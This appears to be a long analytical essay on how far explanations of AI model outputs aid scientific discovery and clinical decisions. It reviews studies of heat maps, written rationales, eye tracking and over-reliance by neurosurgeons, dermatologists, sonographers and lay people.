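Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". A mathematician grasps a concept intuitively when it makes sense to her without step-by-step reasoning, and a report that a pattern holds 78% of the time because of three features doesn't give her that kind of grasp. In his view, she gets advice about which features seem important and which conjectures to drop. The explanation still directs her attention. His objection to the network would also apply to a radiologist's heat map if a simpler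 method could highlight the same region.

### Opacity in discovery and in justification

Many philosophers of science worry that researchers cannot justify conclusions they reach with neural networks, because nobody can follow how a network gets from its inputs to its output. The philosopher Eamon Duede, whose argument Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) develop in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, thinks this depends on how researchers use the output. If they treat it as a finding, or base a medical diagnosis on it, they have to be able to defend it, which the network's opacity makes difficult. If they use it to decide what to investigate, they can defend the eventual finding by other means. The proof of the knot theorem never mentions the network, so a reader can check every line without knowing that a network was involved.

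Duede's other example is a network that DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Given one random place that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network ranked the first higher 85% of the time, against 58.3% for the best existing theory. Its predictions also bore little relation to the theory's, which suggested that the theory was missing something. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of these, including the maximum change in shear stress, together accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. They can now judge a revised theory by whether it fits established physics and predicts aftershocks well, without examining the network.

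The researchers in the earthquake case never looked inside the network, but those in the knot case used attribution. Attribution is a way of interpreting a network, so one could object that the discovery depended on making the network less opaque. Duede replies that the attribution concerned only the inputs, which the mathematicians had chosen and already understood. The proof does not rely on attribution, which only saved time, since the mathematicians could have tried different combinations of inputs to see which predicted best.

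The point about saving time holds for the knots, because there are only 220 ways to choose three inputs from twelve and a researcher could train a model on each. It is much less convincing for the permutations, because no one could try every part of a graph with hundreds of thousands of points. Without attribution, the mathematicians might never have noticed the unusual swaps. Duede's main claim still holds, because the proof of the mathematicians' formula doesn't depend on attribution.

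### When is a lead worth following?

A wrong lead can waste years of work even if nobody mistakes it for a finding. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues treat choosing what to pursue as a comparison of costs and benefits. Someone who investigates an idea may accept it, reject it or remain undecided, and each outcome has some value for knowledge and some cost in time and money. The idea is worth pursuing to the extent that its expected value exceeds its expected cost, with each outcome weighted by how likely it is.

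Suppose a proof would be worth 100 to a mathematician, a failed attempt would be worth nothing, and any attempt would take effort worth 10. If she puts her chance of success at 5%, the expected value is 5 and she should not try. If she raises her estimate to 30% because a network is accurate, the expected value rises to 30 and she should try. A tool that cut that effort to 2 would also make an attempt worthwhile, even at a 5% chance of success.

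Duede thinks a network's accuracy on examples held back from its training is enough to justify pursuing a lead it produces. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think researchers should also ask whether the lead fits with what they already know, because a network can score well on such examples by relying on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions as hypotheses to test, partly because the predictions usually agree with general principles of how proteins fold. But AlphaFold sometimes assigns a stable shape to a part of a protein that has none, which can lead researchers to run pointless experiments.

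Scientists may also pursue poor ideas simply because a model makes them quick to pursue. The false knot conjecture did little harm because the mathematicians could generate counterexamples on a computer, but a mistaken lead would cost far more if refuting it took a clinical trial.

### Explanations tested in biology and medicine

Biologists and doctors cannot prove a hypothesis as mathematicians prove a theorem, so they have to test it. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that when scientists use a model's explanation to explain something in the world, the resulting explanation should, like any other in science, make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Biologists can nearly always invent a story about why evolution must have favoured some trait, and a plausible story about a heat map is no better unless it makes such a prediction.

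They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

[P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)]

All the probabilities take earlier evidence into account. The score is 1 when the hypothesis perfectly explains the evidence, 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when the hypothesis would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence. A hypothesis that has a 90% chance of being true if a test is positive and a 10% chance if it is negative scores 0.8. In a good test, the result would score close to 1 for the hypothesis and close to −1 for its rival.

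In a 2022 study that Boge and Mosig discuss, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours. The researchers took the regions highlighted in its heat maps to be the tumours, but the network could have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. Looking at the images again could not settle this, so they stained the tissue itself with the dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours. The results agreed with the heat maps. This confirmed that the network was responding to tumours but, as Boge and Mosig point out, revealed nothing new about cancer.

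Heat maps from another cancer study were harder to learn from. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify tumours with a DNA repair defect that helps doctors predict whether immunotherapy will work. The maps highlighted areas rich in mucus, which researchers already associated with the defect. The team had used this association to interpret the maps, so they could not also use the maps to test it. A map that highlighted something unexpected would have given them a new hypothesis to investigate.

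Boge and Mosig's best example is a drug study that Feldmann and colleagues published in 2021. Some compounds act on two targets in the body rather than one, which can be useful in a drug. The researchers wanted to know which chemical structures are responsible. They trained models to distinguish the two kinds of compound and used Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, to identify the parts of each molecule that most influenced the predictions. In several of the two-target compounds, these parts together formed caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which suggests they relied on caffeine to predict two-target activity.

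This led the researchers to hypothesize that the compound acts on both targets because it contains caffeine. To check this, they searched earlier publications and found a 2008 study of a different group of caffeine-based molecules, which acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left.

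That supports a connection, but it is weak evidence that caffeine is the cause. Some single-target compounds also contained caffeine, so caffeine alone is not enough to make a compound act on both targets. Boge and Mosig suggest stronger tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether it still acts on both targets, or comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine. The skin cancer researchers tested their lead about sun damage more directly, by teaching students to look for it.

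### An answer that anyone can check

Some AI outputs can settle a question without any explanation of how the model produced them. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so two different points can never end up in the same place.

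Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces Alpöge's map, which takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with three new coordinates. With u standing for 1 + xy, they are:

- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. To refute the conjecture, it is then enough to find two points that the map sends to the same place, because such a map has no inverse. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2 and the map gives the same result, since the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

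Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample resembles Fok and Weld's highlighted maze route in that respect.

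A long proof takes more work to check than a counterexample. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the results that OpenAI released in October 2026, including the proof of combinatorial invariance. Only 21% are counterexamples. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, although a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, but mathematicians can check the other proofs without knowing how the model found them.

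## Do explanations help clinicians more than the prediction alone does?

Guo and colleagues define an explanation's value as what it adds to the prediction it comes with. An accurate prediction improves decisions by itself, so a medical study has to compare clinicians who have both the prediction and the explanation with clinicians who have only the prediction. A hospital that has bought a model has to make the same comparison when it decides what to show clinicians.

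Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. On average, the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point gain. The heat map accounts for the other 0.8, or about one more correct answer for every 125 scans read, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

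### What clinicians rate when they rate an explanation

Asking clinicians what they think of an explanation is much quicker than scoring their diagnoses with and without it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questions that researchers have used. Clinicians were asked whether they agreed that "The system distinguishes normal and tumor brain images successfully" and, in another question, "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?" The first question is about the model rather than the explanation. Answers to the second are clinicians' opinions about a change in accuracy that the researchers could have measured.

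Other questions do concern the explanation, but they measure plausibility. For *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas of a heat map matched their own clinical judgement. Jin and colleagues put the same question to their 35 participants, who gave the maps an average of 6.1 out of 10. They published four of the maps as examples. Two accompanied correct predictions and scored 7.3 and 3.1. The other two accompanied wrong predictions and scored 4.1 and 6.7. A neurosurgeon who trusted the model more when its map looked right would have gone wrong on half of these four scans. (The researchers raise a question about the recorded diagnosis for the scan that scored 6.7, so it may not be a clear-cut error.)

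Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to explanations. The neurosurgeons' average trust in the model was 5.3 out of 10 before they knew anything about it, 6.7 after they saw its accuracy figures, and 6.6 after they used its predictions and heat maps on 25 scans. If the researchers had measured trust only at the beginning and the end, the heat maps might have appeared to increase it.

Clinicians can also think they have understood an explanation when they have not. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six kinds of model output and often overestimated how well they had understood them. Asking them to rate the clarity of the outputs would not have revealed this.

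### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. At the last stage of selection, they excluded 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They kept 51 studies, 37 of which tested feature attributions such as heat maps.

Most of the studies are small. The median number of clinicians was 10, and one study had a single clinician. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They counted any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, and one with 10 to 19 could be rated moderate at best. (The published totals of 31 high, 13 moderate and 8 low add up to 52, so at least one is slightly off.) A study can have a low risk of bias without measuring decisions. In one of the eight, Karagoz and colleagues surveyed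 97 clinicians about heat maps for chest X-rays and reported high ratings for trust and understanding, but did not test whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis.

The reviewers then counted how many studies reported a positive effect on each outcome, leaving out studies that had assessed the outcome only indirectly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
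| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results out of 34 in the row for diagnostic decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they look, because the reviewers accepted either of two baselines, clinicians with a plain prediction or clinicians with no AI. One of their examples of a positive effect is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of it came from the prediction, and the reviewers note elsewhere that the heat maps added no significant benefit. An unknown number of the other positive results may have the same problem. The count also gives a study of four radiologists the same weight as one of 40.

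Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model had misclassified or by scoring clinicians separately on its correct and incorrect predictions. The two positive results both came from Cabitza and colleagues, who designed their explanations to slow clinicians down and make them weigh alternatives. Natali and colleagues saw no improvement when they added coloured maps to the predictions that 16 orthopaedists received. Gallée and colleagues had mixed results with six clinicians, whose confidence rose for both correct and incorrect predictions.

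The two negative results are more worrying. Bergomi and colleagues reported that 10 clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had set it up to get wrong. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the system, and found those explanations harder to understand.

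Six small studies are not enough to establish how often explanations do harm, but they show that high ratings from clinicians are poor evidence of safety. Types of explanation that clinicians rated well elsewhere did not protect them in these studies.

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that example-based and concept-based explanations are more promising than heat maps, but the evidence is thin. The strongest example-based study they review, by Mertes and colleagues, tested 118 people who were not medical experts. It found that images altered to change the model's prediction scored higher than two kinds of heat map on trust, satisfaction and understanding. For concept-based explanations, the reviewers compare three studies of prostate MRI. Heat maps helped two groups of 10 radiologists little, while seven radiologists given concept-based explanations scored lesions more accurately. The studies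 also differed in other ways, so a direct comparison is needed to tell whether the type of explanation made the difference.

### When the neurosurgeons changed their minds

Jin and colleagues recorded three answers for each scan: one before any help, one after the prediction and one after the heat map. Comparing them shows which step changed a neurosurgeon's mind. The neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive form of a tumour called glioma, from lower-grade gliomas. The model classified 22 of the 25 scans correctly. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, a feature attribution method. The researchers chose it from 16 methods because it reflected the model's workings most faithfully.

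Over 759 judgements, the neurosurgeons changed their answer 44 times after seeing the prediction, always to agree with the model. Of these changes, 36 were right and eight were wrong. They changed 13 answers after seeing the heat map, nine for the better and four for the worse. This is too few changes to show that heat maps led to worse changes than predictions did. Ud Din and colleagues count it against the heat maps that 31% of the changes were wrong, compared with 18% after the prediction, but if one of the four wrong changes had been right, the 31% would have been 23%.

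A more useful question is whether the maps helped the neurosurgeons catch the model's mistakes. The published counts include 89 of their judgements on scans that the model got wrong. The neurosurgeons gave the model's wrong answer in 39 of these on their own, in 47 after seeing the prediction and in 46 after seeing the map. The map led a neurosurgeon to abandon the model's wrong answer in three cases and to adopt it in place of a correct one in two.

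According to Jin and colleagues, the maps failed because they gave no reasons and identified no clinical features, so the neurosurgeons had little to help them tell a sound prediction from a faulty one. The timing may also have mattered, because each neurosurgeon had already read the scan and committed to an answer twice before the map appeared. A map that coloured the tumour would have directed them back to a place they had just examined.

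The neurosurgeons wanted explanations mainly when something seemed wrong. Before each map appeared, the researchers asked them whether they wanted to see it. Two-thirds said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never did, although three said yes every time. They were more likely to want a map when the model had contradicted them. They most often said they consulted a map to judge how far to trust the model, to verify its decisions or to resolve a doubt about a prediction, but the maps did little to help with any of these.

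### A deployment in an emergency department

In an experiment, clinicians have time to look at a heat map and know that someone is studying how they use it. Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or near-real clinical care. Ud Din and colleagues emphasize one in which, by their account, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when a model marked up chest X-rays during routine work.

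In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID‐19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) surveyed emergency physicians about their first experiences with a pneumonia-detection tool, used on 202 X-rays during the first wave of the pandemic. Of those who responded, 86% agreed that the tool was easy to use, and 20% reported that it had affected their clinical decisions.

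The deployment also could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because one coloured map served as both. The tool laid this map over each X-ray to show how likely pneumonia was. Physicians who reported no effect may have ignored the map, or checked the areas it highlighted and found what they already expected, and a survey about decisions would not distinguish between the two.

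### Dermatologists who saw the same images twice

The melanoma eye-tracking experiment by Chanda and colleagues produced one of the more favourable results. It compared explanations with the right baseline, the prediction alone. Across the 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly) rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

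The average gain of 2.8 points in balanced accuracy is small, less than half a diagnosis per dermatologist. Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, so one more correct diagnosis raised balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same. If explanations made no difference and each of the 54 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The researchers' own test is more sensitive because it also takes the size of each change into account.

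A bigger problem is the order of the two phases. All the dermatologists saw the predictions without explanations first, and about three weeks later saw the same images in the same sequence with explanations added. The researchers did not tell them the images were the same, and cite studies in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Those studies concerned radiology, however, and memory is only one way a second attempt can differ from a first. By the second phase, the dermatologists also knew the task and the classifier better, and may have been more or less careful.

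The dermatologists may just have followed the classifier more often. In the judgements for which Chanda and colleagues analysed gaze, they disagreed with it in 95 out of 753 cases, down from 109. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its test images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' average in either phase, so they could have improved by deferring to it more, even if they learned nothing about the moles from the explanations.

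The researchers could have separated these possibilities by showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first, or by having another group see the plain predictions twice. If that second group had also improved by 2.8 points, the explanations would not account for any of the gain. If it had got worse through boredom, the explanations would have helped more than the published figures suggest. The experiment shows that dermatologists did better in the phase with explanations, and it is reasonable to suspect that the explanations contributed, but how much is unknown.

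Other results are compatible with a small benefit or none. The 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant for a group that size. An earlier experiment led by Chanda also found that explanations had a slight advantage, but it could have been due to chance. That experiment displayed every feature the classifier detected, including low-confidence ones, whereas the later one displayed only the most confident detections. Years of experience made no difference to how much dermatologists gained, though this may not hold for the primary care physicians and lay people tested in other dermatology experiments in 2026.

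### Opposite effects behind one average

An explanation that has almost no effect on average may still help some clinicians and hinder others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. At Oxford, they asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The clinicians judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The example-based explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

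The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the estimates and 14.3 days with the explanations as well. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The explanations also did not significantly change how far the clinicians moved towards the model, which Nicolson and colleagues measured with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

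If a clinician first estimates 24 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 28 and settles on 27, they have moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.75. Clinicians gave the model's estimate an average weight of 0.65 when they saw it alone and 0.71 when they also saw an explanation.

Individual results varied much more. Six clinicians became more accurate when they had explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Two improved by the full 7.1 days, apparently in opposite ways. For one, the explanations seem to have settled her decisions. She agreed with the model on 49% of images when she saw only its estimates and on 98% once she saw explanations, and she wrote that seeing which area the model had used "improved my level of trust and understanding". Following the model nearly every time was bound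 to help her, because its own average error was only 9.4 days.

The other clinician rarely agreed with the model in either stage (29% and then 37% of images), and wrote that "The algorithm predicted where I should look", although it was sometimes "completely off". The explanation seems to have directed this clinician's attention, and their own estimates improved. But this is only one person's comment, and attempting the task a third time may also have helped. Neither the average error nor asking the two clinicians whether they found the explanations useful could have distinguished them.

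An explanation can also discourage people from using a good model. A third clinician agreed with the model on 97% of images before seeing its explanations. After seeing them, she lost interest in its estimates and agreed on only 69%, and her average error grew by 4.4 days. Some of the other clinicians found the comparisons baffling because the highlighted part of the training image showed a different part of the skull from the image they were assessing.

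The task was unusual because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring its head and comparing the measurement with a growth chart, and nobody is trained to do it by eye. The clinicians had so little expertise in this task that they would have done best to accept all of the model's estimates, as Raz's argument about track records implies. An explanation that directs attention is more useful when the clinician can interpret the area it highlights.

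In this study, unlike in several others, clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved. But age, experience and earlier views on AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to decide who should see explanations. Clinicians' confidence rose slightly at each stage, even though the explanations produced no clear gain in accuracy.

### What gaze shows about use

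Since clinicians' own reports are unreliable, some researchers have recorded where clinicians look. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues fitted 19 intensive care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After examining a patient, the physician chose a dose of fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then displayed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and the physician could change the doses.

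The researchers had made up the recommendations, and the doses for two of the six patients were dangerously high or low. Each recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, how it would affect the patient's chance of dying, which five inputs had mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the system.

The physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations helped physicians catch dangerous advice, we would expect physicians to study them more closely in the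 unsafe cases. The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but apparently because the dose looked wrong to them, not because of anything in the explanations.

There are two reasons for caution. With 19 physicians, the study was too small to detect a moderate difference in attention to the explanations. The explanations for each patient were also identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so physicians had little reason to study them harder when the dose was unsafe. Real explanations would normally change with the recommendation, and might be worth studying more closely.

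The study also shows why looking at an explanation is not the same as using it. Relative to panel size, the physicians looked most at the explanation about past cases, about six times as much as expected by chance. Yet they gave it the lowest usefulness score, 1.4 out of 4. It probably took longer to read because it contained the most text. How much a physician looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful they said it was for any of the four explanations, so neither measure alone can show whether an explanation affected the dose.

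Long or frequent looks can also have more than one cause. In the melanoma experiment, both webcams and the dedicated device recorded more fixations when dermatologists disagreed with the classifier. The dermatologists may have been searching carefully for evidence, or they may have been confused. More experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer fixations, presumably because they found the important features faster, so a brief look may be a sign of skill. Fixation counts also depend on the equipment, so counts from different studies are not comparable. When dermatologists agreed with a plain prediction, webcams recorded an average of 8.2 fixations per image and the dedicated device recorded 19.4.

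Eye tracking is better at ruling out an explanation's influence on attention than at confirming it. If a clinician never looked at an explanation, it cannot have directed her attention, even if she says in a questionnaire that it did. To show that it did, a recording would have to capture her eyes resting on the explanation, moving to the place it concerns and staying there before she decides. Even then, she might only have been checking that the colour lay over something plausible. Chanda and colleagues suggest combining eye tracking with thinking aloud, which would help, although having to talk through a decision may change how people make it.

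### Do clinicians need explanations less as they get used to a model?

These experiments all measured, at most, a clinician's first few hours with a system. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about how explanations would fit into their work. The interviews used a prototype that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning.

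Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at the beginning, when clinicians are deciding whether to trust a tool. After that, the tool's record of being right matters more. Some participants thought explanations would be more useful in complicated cases or for junior staff, who are still learning what to look for. They saw little need for explanations in routine matters such as allocating beds.

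The 14 were forecasting, because none of them had worked with an AI-based decision tool. Eleven had used simpler computerised scoring systems, and the other three worked with paper charts. Their view matches how the neurosurgeons behaved, since most of the neurosurgeons seldom asked for a heat map and their trust rose when they saw the model's accuracy figures. But each neurosurgeon read only 25 scans, too few to show what happens after months of use.

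The interviewees mostly said they would use explanations to direct their attention. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, or that they would consider it alongside everything else they knew about the patient. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was "up to us" to find out what was going on.

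This may be why conflicting explanations did not trouble the participants much. Rahman and colleagues showed them the factors that two attribution methods identified for the same warning. In one of the two scenarios, only one method identified the vital sign that had set off the alarm. The participants were generally content as long as the warning was right, since they would go to the bedside either way. The warning was right in both scenarios, so the interviews do not show how they would have reacted to a persuasive explanation for a false alarm.

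Twelve participants also indicated that they would trust a tool more if its explanations matched their own thinking. Judging explanations by their plausibility in this way conflicts somewhat with using them as a prompt to check the patient. An explanation that matches what the clinician already thinks gives her the least reason to check, while one that surprises her may send her to the bedside but lower her trust in the tool.

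If clinicians come to rely on a tool's track record and stop reading its explanations, they will save time while the tool remains accurate. But they could be slow to notice if it became less accurate, for instance after the hospital began to admit a different mix of patients. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that had followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learn when to trust a model, tire of its explanations or lose some of their own skill.

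## When does an explanation lead an expert to accept a wrong answer?

A clinician who relies heavily on a good model goes wrong mainly on the few cases where the model makes a mistake. Researchers studying over-reliance therefore deliberately include some wrong predictions among the right ones. On the cases with wrong predictions, they compare how often people are right unaided, with the prediction alone, and with both the prediction and an explanation. If accuracy falls when people see the prediction, they attribute that drop to the prediction, and if it falls further when people also see an explanation, they attribute the further drop to the explanation.

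Researchers also have to score cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong. An explanation that helps people tell good predictions from bad ones should raise accuracy on both. If accuracy rises where the model is right and falls where it is wrong, the explanation has only made people agree with the model more often. Average accuracy can improve either way, so either effect could have produced the dermatologists' improvement in the eye-tracking experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

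The effect of explanations is harder to interpret when a study includes no wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and in some cases marked the area that supported it. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who don't specialise in reading X-rays, were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with the markings (p = 0.042). Radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. But all of the advice was correct, so a physician who copied every suggestion without looking at the X-ray would have got every diagnosis right. The markings may have helped the non-specialists find the abnormality, or may just have made them more willing to accept the diagnosis.

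### Lay people and written rationales

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment with planted errors, which involved 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 under a new title.

After a short lesson on melanoma, each lay person classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose each person's photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. Each person saw the model's prediction with one of four additions: a confidence score, a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale. Some answered before they saw the model's output and others saw it from the start.

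The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed with assistance, in percentage points.

| Assistance | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. Compared with the plain prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, both changes mean that people agreed with the model more often. The rationales did not help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Neither change is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.183 and 0.108), but the difference between them is (p = 0.032).

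Overall accuracy still rose most with rationales, because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose rationales. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, rationales would beat the plain prediction as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. Most of the benefit from assistance was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, while accuracy on melanomas hardly changed.

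The rationales came from a separate model, not the classifier that made the predictions. The researchers gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, each photograph and its predicted diagnosis, and told it to explain the reasons for that diagnosis. They instructed it to list only criteria it was certain of and say nothing else, which left no room for disputing the diagnosis. GPT-4V seldom invented a feature, but it often cited standard criteria that the image only partly met. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the rationale included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

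Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Their results therefore concern rationales that argue only for a verdict someone else had already reached, and may not apply to rationales that also mention evidence against it.

When the model was wrong, rationales also made lay people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they were more confident about their wrong answers when a language model had explained the prediction.

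### Were the physicians resilient?

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with autocomplete but no list of options to choose from. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a type of skin lymphoma. The model's accuracy was about 79%.

Without assistance, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. Assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The plain prediction helped most (25.8 points) and rationales helped least (17.7). Among lay people, the order was reversed. But DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference between these two was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with rationales to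 4 points better.

Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". They argue that a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

That may be true, but physicians who start at 11.5% have very little accuracy to lose. Each combination of explanation and order had about 19 physicians, who together saw roughly 48 wrong predictions. If their unaided accuracy on those photographs was also about 11.5%, they would have got five or six right on their own. Lay people with rationales lost about three in ten of the correct answers they would otherwise have given, assuming their accuracy on those images was near their average of 69.7%. The same proportional loss among the physicians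 would be fewer than two answers, too few for an experiment of this size to detect.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of who followed the model. Suppose a patient has neither psoriasis nor Lyme disease, and a physician first types "psoriasis" and then replaces it with the model's "Lyme disease". She has followed a wrong prediction, but she scores zero both times. Strictly speaking, she has not over-relied, since her own judgement was also wrong, but her expertise did not protect her from the model's error. Counting how often the physicians' final answers matched the model's wrong ones would be more informative.

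The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct predictions. With assistance, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the model's accuracy. One of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have ranked the model's suggestion below their own. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore have been a reluctance to rank any of the model's suggestions first.

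Xu and colleagues gave the medical students the same task as the physicians to separate the effect of expertise from that of difficulty. They classed a participant as deferential if that person gave no correct answers on the images the model got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.037).

This comparison is fairer, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A person who ignored the model completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two such images in a row 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. Someone who was right 70% of the time would miss both only 9% of the time. Less skilled people are more likely to be labelled deferential even if they never look at the prediction. Some of the difference in unaided accuracy between deferential lay people (65.8%)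 and the others (72.5%) therefore follows from how deference is defined.

Rationales did appear to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without assistance, and the improvement persisted when the model's prediction was wrong. A physician who knows when she is probably wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

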